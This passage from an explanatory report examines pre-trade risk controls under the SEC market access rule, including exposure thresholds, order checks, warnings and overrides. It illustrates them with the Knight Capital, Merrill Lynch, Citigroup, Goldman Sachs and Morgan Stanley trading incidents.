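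The SEC accepted that full counting can greatly overstate the exposure of such firms. It let them discount outstanding orders by the likelihood that they will execute, as long as a reasonable risk model supports the discount. The firm must keep monitoring the model's accuracy and adjust the calculation when necessary. The test then becomes

P + pO + pv ≤ T

where p is the estimated share of order value that will execute. With p at 4 percent, the market maker could work with a threshold of $5 million. Completed trades still count in full, so a program whose orders fill one after another would stop at about $5 million of positions, far sooner than under the $50 million threshold.

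The discount understates exposure when many orders fill at once. If orders count at 4 percent of their value, a $5 million threshold allows $125 million of them to be outstanding together. A sudden fall in the market could fill most of a market maker's buy orders within moments, and a model fitted to ordinary days would not predict that. A firm that discounts its orders therefore has good reason to set a second limit on their total undiscounted value.

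Exchanges now offer their members several kinds of limits. The New York Stock Exchange had one gross limit that counted both open and executed orders. In 2024 it added separate limits for open orders and executed orders because market participants had asked for them, according to the SEC's *Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 7.19* (2024). A limit on open orders caps what a firm has waiting in the market at any moment. It would do little against a fault like Knight's if the orders filled almost at once, because each execution would make room for another order.

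### Gross, net and loss limits

A gross limit adds purchases and short sales together, while a net limit subtracts one from the other. Netting makes sense within a single security, because a firm that buys 1,000 shares in a company and sells 1,000 of the same shares has no remaining exposure to their price. Netting across different securities can badly understate exposure, as with Knight's long and short positions.

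Netting is even riskier when it includes open orders. In one of Cboe's optional limits, open buy orders offset open sell orders, so a firm with $50 million of each would show a net exposure of zero. If the market fell and only the buy orders executed, the firm would own $50 million of shares.

BrokerTec, a platform for trading US government bonds, avoids this problem by calculating the two sides separately. According to *Viewing and Managing Firm Risk Settings*, a guide from CME Group, the platform's owner, the largest possible long position is the net position from completed trades plus all open buy orders. The largest possible short position is the net position plus all open sell orders. The firm with $50 million of orders on each side would therefore show $50 million of potential exposure in each direction.

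BrokerTec has a separate limit on net position, which combines completed trades with the incoming order. In the guide's example, a trader is already short 15 million. Selling another 10 million would leave the trader short 25 million, while buying 20 million would leave the trader long 5 million. The second order is twice as large but leaves a much smaller position, so a net limit would rightly be more likely to allow it.

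The word "gross" has two meanings. In the exposure formula above, it refers to a firm's current positions. The gross limits at Cboe and the New York Stock Exchange instead apply to the total of the day's purchases and sales. A market maker that buys and then sells $1 million of shares 100 times in a day uses $200 million of such a limit and ends the day holding nothing. The limit must therefore be high enough for a full day's business, which leaves a lot of room for a fault early in the morning. But it can catch a program that keeps buying and selling the same shares at a small loss each time, which a limit on current positions would miss.

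None of these totals accounts for some assets being riskier than others. BrokerTec deals with this for some US Treasury securities by stating limits in "10 year equivalent" terms. This converts each bond into the amount of ten-year notes that would gain or lose as much from a change in interest rates, so a long-term bond, which is riskier, uses more of the limit than a short-term one of the same value.

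A loss limit stops trading when losses reach a set amount. Losses are what the firm ultimately cares about, but the limit reacts late, because it takes effect only after the firm has bought something and the price has moved. It also depends on market prices, which the firm's own orders may be distorting. If a malfunctioning program's buying pushes up a stock's price, the shares can show a profit on paper until the firm tries to sell them.

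Knight automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit and loss limits, according to a footnote in the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The router had no comparable stop. A loss limit alone would not have satisfied the market access rule. It works better as a second defence, for example when a position within the threshold falls sharply in value.

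### What an enforced limit would have done at Knight

Knight built up a gross position of $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. It lost about $460 million, or 6.9 percent of the final position. Assuming a constant growth rate and loss percentage, we can roughly estimate how much an automatic limit would have saved.

| Enforced gross limit | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
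|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $10 million | 4 seconds | $700,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $6.9 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None (actual event) | 45 minutes | over $460 million |

The first row applies the unenforced limit on Knight's 33 Account.

The assumption of an even pace is certainly wrong. The fault spread from one server to all eight, so positions may have grown more slowly at first and faster later. This affects the times in the table but not the losses, which depend only on the size of the position when the limit stops trading.

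The assumption of a constant loss ratio matters more. Knight's trades moved prices against it, and a smaller position would have moved them less. A $100 million position spread over 154 stocks averages about $650,000 a stock, which would have been much easier to sell than the $43 million a stock Knight ended up with. The loss estimates for the lower limits are therefore probably too high.

The table also assumes that the limit works without delay. At Knight's average pace, a delay of one second would add $2.5 million to the position, more than the limit on the 33 Account. A delay of two minutes would add about $300 million. A limit that took its figures from PMON, Knight's monitoring tool, would have been late that morning because PMON was delayed, so the software enforcing the limit would have needed its own count of the orders leaving the router.

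The final positions also understate how much Knight traded. If the router bought a stock and later sold some of it, the final position includes only the difference. The SEC did not publish the total value of the trades. A limit on the day's purchases and sales would have tripped earlier than the table suggests if there was much trading in both directions, and so would a limit that counted outstanding orders.

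Fourth, a $2 million limit was plausible for one account but not for a whole firm that handled a tenth of US share trading. The firm-wide threshold would have been far higher, and ordinary business would already have used part of it. If the threshold had been $1 billion, for example, with $600 million already in use, the faulty orders would have used the remaining $400 million in 2 minutes and 42 seconds, for an estimated loss of $28 million.

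These corrections could change any single figure considerably, but not the broad result. Even a $1 billion limit, with none of it already used, would have kept the estimated loss to less than a fifth of the $365 million in cash that Knight had reported at the end of June. For Knight, having some automatic limit mattered much more than setting it at exactly the right level.

A net limit would have protected the firm far less. If the net position had grown evenly to its final $350 million, a $100 million net limit would have tripped after nearly 13 minutes. By then the gross position would have been about $1.9 billion and the estimated loss about $130 million. A $400 million net limit might never have tripped.

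### Separate gateways

A large firm sends orders through many gateways, the computers that connect it to the markets. If each of k gateways enforces its own limit of L without counting orders sent through the others, the firm's total exposure can reach k × L. Ten gateways with limits of $10 million each allow a total exposure of $100 million, even when every gateway is working correctly.

Limits on individual stocks have the same weakness if the firm has no overall limit. If Knight had enforced a $5 million limit on each stock, its positions could still have reached $770 million, because the faulty orders involved 154 stocks.

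One remedy is to divide the overall threshold among the gateways so that their limits add up to no more than T. In the SEC's example, a customer has a credit threshold of $1 million and access to five markets, and the broker-dealer may set a limit of $200,000 at each market. The broker-dealer must assume that the customer has used all the credit at the other four markets, so it may not raise one limit even if credit remains unused elsewhere. The total therefore never exceeds T, but a customer with no other orders could not buy $300,000 of shares on the market with the best price. The alternative is for the separate systems to share information. The SEC's staff wrote that a firm using several stand-alone systems has to coordinate them.

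One set of Cboe's limits used to count both open and executed orders, but applied separately to each port, a single connection between a firm and the exchange. Another set applied to everything under a firm's identifier, but counted only executed trades. The SEC's *Proposed Rule Change to Amend Interpretation and Policy .03 to Rule 11.13* (2024) explains Cboe's proposal for limits that count both open and executed orders under a firm's identifier. These limits came into use in early 2025, but they cover only the orders that a firm sends to that exchange. Both Cboe and the New York Stock Exchange tell members that the exchange's limits supplement the firm's own controls and do not by themselves ensure compliance with the market access rule.

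The market access rule leaves some exposure out of the total. The SEC's staff considered a customer with a $5 million credit limit, and said the broker-dealer only has to reduce the available credit when the customer sends securities orders to an exchange or alternative trading system. Futures, swaps and trades with dealers outside those markets don't have to count, although the broker-dealer should consider them when it sets the limit. A customer with accounts at five broker-dealers could also reach $25 million in total, even if each firm properly enforced a $5 million limit.

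These gaps help explain why the futures industry relies less on pre-trade limits for total positions. FIA calls such a limit a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading, because a firm that trades through several channels cannot easily work out its positions accurately in time. It recommends that brokers calculate a customer's overall credit exposure after trades, when they can include the whole portfolio and the collateral behind it.

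The SEC's approach is better suited to a fast malfunction, as the Knight figures show, but FIA's shows more accurately whether a customer can pay its debts. A firm can use both, with a quick, incomplete count to stop orders and a slower, fuller calculation to decide how much trading to allow.

### Simultaneous orders

Even when all gateways share one total, the firm can still exceed its threshold. Suppose the threshold is $10 million and exposure stands at $9 million. Two gateways each receive an order for $800,000 at the same instant. Both read the total as $9 million, calculate a new total of $9.8 million, and approve the order. The firm's exposure is now $10.6 million. With 20 simultaneous orders of that size, it would be $25 million. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which computer acts first.

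The solution is to reserve the money before approving the order. The software must read the total, compare it with the threshold and add the new order in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first gateway's request raises the total to $9.8 million. The second gateway's request can begin only after that, and it fails because it would raise the total to $10.6 million. The reservation stays in place until the exchange reports that the order has executed, been rejected or been cancelled. If that report goes missing, the software should keep the reservation until somebody finds out what happened, since the order may still be live or may already have executed.

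This makes the total exact, but it slows trading down because every order has to go through the same counter, one at a time, however many gateways the firm has. If the counter is in another building and a message takes half a millisecond each way, every order is delayed by at least an extra millisecond. The SEC noted in 2010 that firms were already routing orders in milliseconds or even microseconds, so a fast trading firm could lose much of its business because of this delay.

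A firm can reduce the delay by reserving larger amounts in advance. For example, the central counter might allocate $1 million to each gateway, which can then approve orders without checking with the counter again until the money runs low. The total stays within the firm's limit because the counter has already deducted every allocation. However, one gateway may have to reject orders while another has unused money.

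Another option is to accept a small overshoot. Cboe evaluates its limits in a separate process that receives a record of every trade. When a firm breaches a limit, the process signals all the exchange's matching units, the computers that pair buyers with sellers, to reject the firm's new orders. The signal normally reaches them in less than a millisecond, but Cboe promises only its "best efforts". An order that is already matching with several others may finish executing, and orders that Cboe has forwarded to other exchanges may still execute.

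The overshoot is roughly the rate of trading multiplied by the delay. At Knight's average pace, one millisecond of delay would have added about $2,500, which is trivial next to any sensible threshold. A single very large order, or thousands of orders in the same millisecond, could add much more. A firm that relies on a fast but inexact limit therefore also needs to cap the size of each order and the number of orders it can send in a short period.

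### Choosing the threshold

The threshold has to be low enough to prevent a dangerous loss and high enough to let normal business through. The firm's capital determines the upper end of the range. If the firm can afford to lose A, and expects to lose at most a fraction r of its exposure in a bad case, the threshold should be no higher than

T = A / r

A firm that can afford to lose $20 million, and that takes Knight's 6.9 percent loss as its bad case, could set a threshold of up to about $290 million. If it mainly trades small companies, whose shares are hard to sell quickly, it might assume a 20 percent loss instead, which would lower the maximum threshold to $100 million. The assumed loss percentage is the weakest part of this calculation, because the worst losses tend to come in conditions the firm has not seen before.

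A customer's past activity determines how low the threshold can be. A firm can take the customer's highest exposure over the past year and add a margin for growth and busy days. If the customer has never gone above $8 million, a $10 million threshold would rarely block genuine orders, while a $500 million threshold would stop almost no serious errors. If normal business requires a higher threshold than the firm's capital can support, the firm must hold more capital, trade less or measure its exposure more accurately.

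The SEC expects a broker-dealer to investigate each customer's business, financial condition and trading patterns, and to record how it arrived at the threshold. FIA lists similar factors for the credit limits that brokers calculate after trades: the customer's capital, trading style, experience, risk tolerance and arrangements for clearing (the process that settles trades after execution). FIA also says that staff independent of trading should set and change pre-trade position limits whenever possible, which goes further than the market access rule.

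A customer's business model affects the choice of threshold as much as its wealth does. A pension fund that buys shares a few times a month may have far more money than a market maker, but its exposure on a given day is easier to predict, so a firm can set the fund's threshold closer to its past activity. A market maker's exposure rises and falls all day, and a threshold that is too tight could stop it from quoting when prices are moving fast. The market maker may do better with a higher overall threshold and lower ones for single stocks or sectors.

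Some customers are brokers that serve thousands of investors. The SEC's staff treat the broker as the customer, so the firm sets one threshold for all of the broker's orders together. One investor's mistake could use up the whole amount and block everyone else's orders. The firm may ask the broker for assurances that it limits each of its own customers, but these do not replace the threshold.

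## Checks for erroneous and duplicate orders

A threshold on total exposure limits how much a firm can lose, but it lets mistaken orders through until the total reaches the threshold. If a firm has a $100 million threshold and has already used $20 million of it, a mistyped order for $70 million would still reach the market. Order-level checks examine each order, or a short burst of orders, for signs of a mistake and can stop the first mistaken order.

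In its July 2024 guidance, FIA says that local checks of this kind, rather than credit controls, should be the main defence against unintended trading. It reasons that order checks keep accidents from disrupting the market, while credit controls keep customers from owing more than they can pay. FIA says these practices also apply to trading systems that use AI.

FIA represents the industry that runs these checks and offers no figures for its claim that they have proven effective, but the Knight case gives its position some support. A firm-wide threshold would have capped Knight's loss at perhaps tens of millions of dollars, whereas the right order check would have stopped the faulty orders almost at once.

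### How each check works

The limits in this table are only illustrations.

| Check | Input | The order fails if | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | Number of shares | it is for more than 10,000 shares | Reject the order |
| Maximum order value | Shares multiplied by price | it is worth more than $500,000 | Reject the order |
| Price collar | Order price and market price | its price is more than 5 percent from the market | Reject the order |
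| Duplicate detection | The order and recent orders | it repeats the same stock, side, price and size too often | Reject further copies |
| Message-rate limit | Messages sent in a rolling period | the firm has already sent 200 in the past second | Reject new orders until the rate falls |
| Repeated-execution limit | Trades since a person last stepped in | the strategy has already traded 50 times | Disable the strategy until a person restarts it |

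The specification that NYSE (2025) publishes for its members includes separate limits on an order's size and value. These catch different errors, because 5,000 shares could be worth $10,000 in one company and $3 million in another. Members can also limit an order to a percentage of the stock's average daily volume over the previous 20 trading days. A 10 percent limit would allow 500,000 shares in a stock that trades 5 million a day, but only 7,900 in a stock that trades 79,000. Members may choose any percentage from 1 to 999,999,999, so the exchange does not prevent them from setting a limit too high to have any practical effect. FIA recommends that a system reject all orders in a security until somebody has set a size limit for it.

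Limits on single orders also help contain the small overshoot that exposure limits can allow. NYSE, which checks total exposure in a separate process as Cboe does, advises firms to use single-order limits for this purpose.

NYSE applies a price collar by default, and members can only tighten it during regular trading hours. For a buy order, NYSE normally starts from the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell and adds 15 cents or a percentage of that price, whichever is greater. The percentage is 10 percent for stocks up to $25, 5 percent up to $50 and 3 percent above that. If the lowest offer is $40, NYSE rejects a buy order priced at $42 or more. The collar doesn't cover market orders. It also doesn't cover orders in NYSE-listed stocks that arrive before the opening auction, a gap that Knight's collar also had.

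A collar's effectiveness depends on its reference price. FIA warns that collars can become too narrow when markets are under stress or a product rarely trades, and will then block sensible orders. A collar that follows the market can also let bad orders through, because a faulty program's own buying raises both the price and the collar. The program can then move the price a long way in small steps.

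To detect duplicates, NYSE compares each order with the previous one on the same side from the same connection. If the stock, price and number of shares all match, a counter goes up by one; otherwise it returns to one. When the counter reaches the member's limit, the exchange rejects further copies. The member chooses a time window between half a second and ten seconds.

A duplicate check that looks only at consecutive orders would miss a program that alternates between two stocks. Knight's router was trading 154 stocks, so successive child orders may often have been for different companies. A firm could compare each order with everything it sent in the past ten seconds, but this would also catch routers that properly divide a large order into equal pieces. FIA's guidance has no separate check for duplicates, although the market access rule requires one.

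Message-rate limits mainly protect computer systems from overload. FIA says they should never block a cancellation, since a firm that has sent too many orders must be able to withdraw them. These limits slow a faulty trading system but don't stop it. If each of Knight's orders produced one execution, a limit of 500 orders a second would have cut its rate from about 1,500 to 500, and Knight would still have built up about $2.2 billion of positions in 45 minutes.

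A repeated-execution limit ends the fault by switching the strategy off. FIA wants the trading firm, rather than its broker or the exchange, to set this limit because the right number depends on the strategy. A busy router needs a separate count for each parent order, because its combined trades would reach any low limit within moments on an ordinary day. Knight's fault produced an average of about 18,900 executions per parent order. A limit of 100 on each would have stopped it after about 21,200 executions in total, roughly half a percent of the actual number.

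### Comparing child orders with the parent

The check that best fits Knight's fault is simpler than any of these. A router should never buy or sell more shares than the parent order asked for. If Q is the parent quantity, E the number of shares already executed, O the number in outstanding child orders and q the size of the next child order, the order passes only if

E + O + q ≤ Q

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and the router has sent five child orders of 100 each. Three have executed and two are outstanding, so the executed quantity E is 300 and the outstanding quantity O is 200. A sixth order for 100 would bring the total to 600, so the check rejects it. If the exchange confirms that it has cancelled one of the outstanding orders, O falls to 100 and the router can send a replacement.

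Knight had no such check. Because of the fault, it traded an average of about 1.9 million shares per parent order. The check would have caught the fault at the first excess child order, before Knight had any unwanted shares. The SEC described the parent orders only as small, but even if each of the 212 had been for 5,000 shares, they would have totaled 1.06 million shares, compared with the 397 million Knight traded.

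Power Peg once had a similar safeguard, a counter that Knight disconnected in 2005. A check inside the router can therefore fail along with the router. Running the check as a separate program between the router and the exchange, with its own record of parent orders and executions, is safer. FIA recommends that firms compare their records with a "drop copy", a report of their executions that the exchange sends separately and almost immediately. The checking program could use this report to confirm E.

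Rejecting the excess order is also not enough, because a router with Power Peg's fault would keep sending more. A correctly working router should never exceed the parent quantity, so even one excess order is good evidence of a malfunction and justifies disconnecting the router at once. Disconnecting it would be an overreaction to a single order that is only slightly too large.

The test slows the router, which must wait for the first exchange to confirm the cancellation before moving a child order to another exchange. The program must also update Q whenever the customer changes the order.

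The test doesn't work for a market maker's quotes, because the firm's own software generates them and there is no parent order to compare them with. A market-making desk has to rely instead on limits that someone has chosen. Knight's $7.5 million loss in October 2011 came from such a desk.

### Choosing the limits

A tighter order-size limit stops more errors but also blocks more valid orders. The comparison of three possible limits below uses invented but plausible figures for a broker that handles 1 million valid orders and 100 mistaken ones in a year. Blocking a valid order costs $50 in delay and staff time, and an error that reaches the market costs an average of $10,000.

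| Limit per order | Valid orders blocked | Errors passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares | 10,000 | 10 | $600,000 |
| 50,000 shares | 1,000 | 20 | $250,000 |
| 500,000 shares | 10 | 70 | $700,500 |

The middle limit costs the least, even though it lets through twice as many errors as the tightest one. Of the 1,080 orders it blocks, only 80 are mistakes, or about one in 14. With the tightest limit, the figure is about one in 112. Because nearly all blocked orders are valid, the staff who review them may start to approve them without looking closely.

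Assuming that every error costs the same understates the cost of the loosest limit, because a limit of 500,000 shares lets through much larger errors than a limit of 10,000 does. If the errors that pass the loosest limit cost $50,000 each on average, its total cost rises to about $3.5 million. A firm that cannot afford one very large error has reason to choose a tighter limit than the average costs suggest, and to accept more interruptions.

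Better information can help a firm block fewer valid orders and let fewer errors through. A limit based on each stock's normal volume can be tight for a small company and generous for a large one, while a single limit in shares will be too loose for the small company or too tight for the large one. Volumes change, so the limits need regular review. NYSE Regulation's *Broker-Dealer Member Annual Compliance Memo* (2026) tells firms to reassess their controls regularly, including any algorithms and risk software from outside suppliers. The most useful evidence for such a review is the firm's own record of valid orders it blocked and errors it let through.

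### Merrill Lynch's limits

Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, had most of the standard checks but set many of its limits too high for them to work. In September 2016 it agreed to pay a $12.5 million penalty, then the largest under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 a day. Limits for some other strategies were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began.

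One of the smaller US stock exchanges, run by MIAX, rejects any order for more than 25,000 shares by default. Members can choose a different limit of up to 1 million shares (MIAX, 2023).

According to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, SEC Actions' summary of the SEC's order, Merrill used hard blocks, which users cannot override, for order size, order value, price and duplicates. The value limit for most orders from its institutional share-trading business was $250 million each. Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of the limits, which is a weak arrangement because a unit loses money straight away when an order is blocked, while others in the market may bear most of the damage from an error that passes.

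The SEC found that Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In September 2012 a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 Tyco shares to the market for immediate execution, though the customer had asked for it to be spread over the day. The price rose 4 percent in less than two seconds. In April 2013 Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 Qualys shares, and the price fell more than 99 percent, also in less than two seconds.

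The customers had wanted to trade these amounts, but not so quickly. A limit of 50,000 shares on incoming customer orders would have blocked valid orders. The same limit on orders leaving the firm could have stopped the sudden trades and still let the intended ones through in small pieces. Firms can set much lower size limits on outgoing orders than on incoming ones, as long as their routers normally divide large orders.

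Six exchanges fined Merrill another $3 million over the same period. Their announcement, in Markets Media's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, describes an error in May 2013 that would have been harder to catch. With less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares in Anadarko Petroleum, about 12 percent of the stock's average daily volume. Worried that part of the order was stuck, the trader entered a second order for 150,000 shares, using an algorithm set to sell aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled every trade at $87.56 or below.

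A limit of 10 percent of daily volume would have blocked the first order but not the second, which was only about 4.5 percent. A check for identical orders would also have missed the second order, because it was for a different number of shares. Average daily volume is also a poor guide to how many buyers there are in the final seconds of trading. A price collar on the orders the algorithm sent would have been more useful, if it also covered market orders or turned them into orders with a minimum price.

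Some of Merrill's trading desks had no price check when the rule took effect in July 2011. The exchanges also found that Merrill's size and value limits were too high to work without other checks, and that its controls on malfunctioning software were too narrow. Over about three years, Merrill had asked the exchanges more than 200 times to cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices. Each request was evidence that an error had passed Merrill's checks. Its periodic reviews confirmed that the blocks worked as set but did not assess whether the limits were low enough. Knight's reviews had a similar gap.

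### Errors that pass every check

Suppose an investor means to sell 300 shares at about $50 and clicks "buy" by mistake. The order is small, its price is close to the market and it does not repeat an earlier one. The router buys 300 shares, so the child orders match the parent. Nothing in the order shows that the investor meant to sell. An order also doesn't show that an investor picked the wrong company, or that a program is buying a sensible number of shares for a bad reason.

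Software can catch some of these errors by testing the information behind an order. FIA recommends checking the market data a trading program uses, for example by measuring how old it is and how far a price has moved from the previous one. If the data looks wrong, the system blocks the resulting orders and alerts staff. Such a check might have stopped the Knight desk that was quoting from artificial data in October 2011, even if each quote was of ordinary size. But it would not help when a program generates a wrong order from correct data.

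A fuller record of the customer's instructions would help in other cases. If Merrill's software had recorded that the Tyco customer wanted to trade over the whole day, it could have rejected an order for immediate execution. Firms could then compare parent and child orders by timing, stock, side and worst acceptable price as well as quantity. These checks would still miss a mistake in the instruction itself. The investor who clicked "buy" would get 300 unwanted shares, and a program that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake could continue until it reached a repeated-execution limit or the firm's capital threshold.

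## Warnings, overrides, limit changes and kill switches

A person may still be able to send an order that fails a check. A soft block, unlike a hard block, is a warning that the user can dismiss. Staff may also be able to raise a limit or switch off a check. Firms allow this because most orders that fail a tight check are valid. The drawback is that the person deciding whether to send the order often believes it is correct.

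### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's broker-dealer in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. Two UK regulators investigated and fined the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give the same account of the main events.

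The trader was selling a basket, a group of shares traded together, to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A separate tool for building such baskets was out of service, so the trader entered the order directly in PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE accepted the size either as a sum of money or as a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket, which contained orders in 349 stocks, was more than 7,600 times too large.

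The trader then checked a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen gave the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the whole list. A soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million had also been triggered. Its message, at the bottom of the list, was only that the total value could not be found because market data was missing.

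The hard blocks stopped 58 orders that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. A second pop-up showed that the remaining 291 orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This pop-up was short and its figure was correct, so the first pop-up's layout cannot fully explain the error. The trader had already seen the expected number and may have thought the second pop-up was a formality.

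The orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which began to sell the shares in small pieces scheduled over the day. Its own checks suspended most of the orders after they had started trading.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | not given | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
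| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

At 9:07 the trader saw a large and growing short position on a risk display and realised something was wrong. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30. If the sales continued at their average pace, they added roughly $350 million to the total in those three and a half minutes.

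The hard blocks, the suspensions and the slow schedule had kept more than 99 percent of the basket out of the market, but the rest was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup's monitoring staff did not stop the orders either. The staff who normally watched such orders were on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for them did not pass on 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. Its staff were calling other trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts it should have shown, and that team sent its first e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

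The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the firm had none in London. It added one there within two weeks. It also cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and added a hard block on orders larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume.

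These changes would have stopped a $444 billion basket, but a smaller mistake could still get through. A $3 billion basket would be under the new limit, though it is more than twice what Citigroup sold that morning. Spread over 349 stocks, it would average less than $9 million a stock, so its individual orders might also pass the other two blocks. For errors of that size, the firm would still depend on a trader reading a warning.

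The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling.

### Making a warning useful

In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning that some orders would carry a price limit. The trader later explained that traders often saw this message because of problems with market data. In this case a software update had wrongly attached limits to the firm's own orders. The trader found out only when the basket was slow to execute, and the loss was minor.

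Dismissing such warnings is reasonable from the trader's point of view. If a trader gets 20 warnings a day for 250 trading days and only one points to a real error, clicking through is the right choice 4,999 times out of 5,000. More training is unlikely to keep anyone alert at those odds. The firm has to cut the number of pointless warnings or make the important ones look different.

Firms can use records of overrides to decide which warnings to change. If traders dismiss one type of warning hundreds of times and the orders are nearly always valid, the limit behind it is probably too tight. If some of the dismissed warnings were correct, the firm should consider replacing the warning with a hard block. According to the PRA, Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate.

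A warning also works better if it requires information the trader has not already given. Citigroup's final pop-up showed a total and required a click. If it had required the trader to type the intended dollar value, the trader would presumably have entered 58 million, and the software could have compared that with $196 billion and rejected the basket. For very large orders, a firm can have a second person enter the intended value.

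The software also needs a rule for missing data. PTE could not calculate the value of the basket, so it showed an uninformative message and let the trader continue. Rejecting every basket whose value is unknown would be safer, but a failed price feed would then stop the whole desk. Using the previous day's price is a reasonable compromise. That price might be wrong by a few percent, which hardly matters when the basket is several thousand times too large.

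### Goldman Sachs: blocks lifted by hand

Goldman Sachs's automatic blocks worked on the morning of its options trading error until an employee lifted them. On 20 August 2013, the firm sent about 16,000 mispriced orders for options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell shares at a set price (SEC, 2015). Goldman had introduced new software to match its internal options orders with those of clients. A configuration error turned "contingent orders" into live ones, all priced at $1.

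The orders went to the exchanges in less than an hour, before the market opened. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts had traded, representing 150 million shares.

Goldman had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing options messages when their rate exceeded a set level. An employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, lifted several of them. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported that he believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policies on the circuit breakers, and that the staff responsible for the circuit breakers did not fully understand those policies.

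Somebody must be able to lift a block of this kind, because a busy market can cause a burst of messages just as a fault can. Staff cannot tell which it is from the rate alone, but in this case they could have looked at a sample of the orders. Options on many different shares, all priced at exactly $1, would have been hard to explain as ordinary trading.

A better price check would have made the decision unnecessary. Goldman used much wider price limits before the opening than during regular hours, and the SEC said that suitable limits would have blocked thousands of the orders. The exchanges later cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices, so Goldman avoided much of the damage that Knight had to bear.

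Separately from the incident, the SEC found that Goldman calculated only once every 30 minutes how much of its capital threshold it had used, and had no automatic way to stop orders that went over. For several months it left some business units out of the calculation. Goldman paid $7 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### Morgan Stanley: a credit limit raised twice in a day

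On 25 October 2012, less than three months after Knight's loss, a trader at the broker Rochdale Securities bought about $525 million of Apple shares through Morgan Stanley. Rochdale's daily limit was $200 million. When the SEC announced a settlement with Morgan Stanley in December 2014, it said the firm's electronic trading desk had raised the limit to $500 million and later to $750 million so that it could execute the orders as they kept coming.

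The trader, David Miller, was committing fraud and later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, according to American Banker's *Morgan Stanley to Pay $4 Million in SEC Market Access Case*. Morgan Stanley's desk did not know about the fraud. The SEC's order, as quoted in NYU Law's case record, *Morgan Stanley and Co. LLC*, names Miller as the person at Rochdale the desk was dealing with that day. Any assurance from him was therefore worthless as evidence for a higher limit. Calling one of Rochdale's senior managers, or checking whether the firm could afford the purchase, would have been a better test.

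Fox News' *Morgan Stanley paying $4M to settle SEC charges* reported that Rochdale lost $5.3 million and went out of business. The loss was about 1 percent of the purchases. At the same rate, purchases of $200 million, the original limit, would have lost about $2 million. Keeping that limit would not have prevented the fraud, but it would have kept it smaller, and the rejected orders would have given both firms a reason to ask questions.

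Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty without admitting or denying wrongdoing, and said it had updated its written procedures.

### Procedures for changing a limit

A firm needs to decide who may change a limit, on what evidence, with whose approval and for how long, and whether the limit returns to its old level automatically.

A written rule about who may change a limit does little if the software doesn't enforce it. Citigroup required a risk committee to approve changes to the maximum size in its system for quoting equity derivatives. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes without that approval, and the PRA found that the traders did not know they needed it. Goldman's employee was also mistaken about his authority. Software can prevent both mistakes by blocking changes by anyone not on an approved list.

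These figures are also a reason to make approval depend on the direction of the change. Citigroup's traders made about 70 changes a month, too many for a committee to examine properly. Only 31 of the 985 changes, about two a month, raised the maximum. A firm could let staff tighten a limit at once and require approval only to loosen it. Tightening can also do harm, such as by blocking a trade that would reduce risk, but the firm can usually correct that within minutes.

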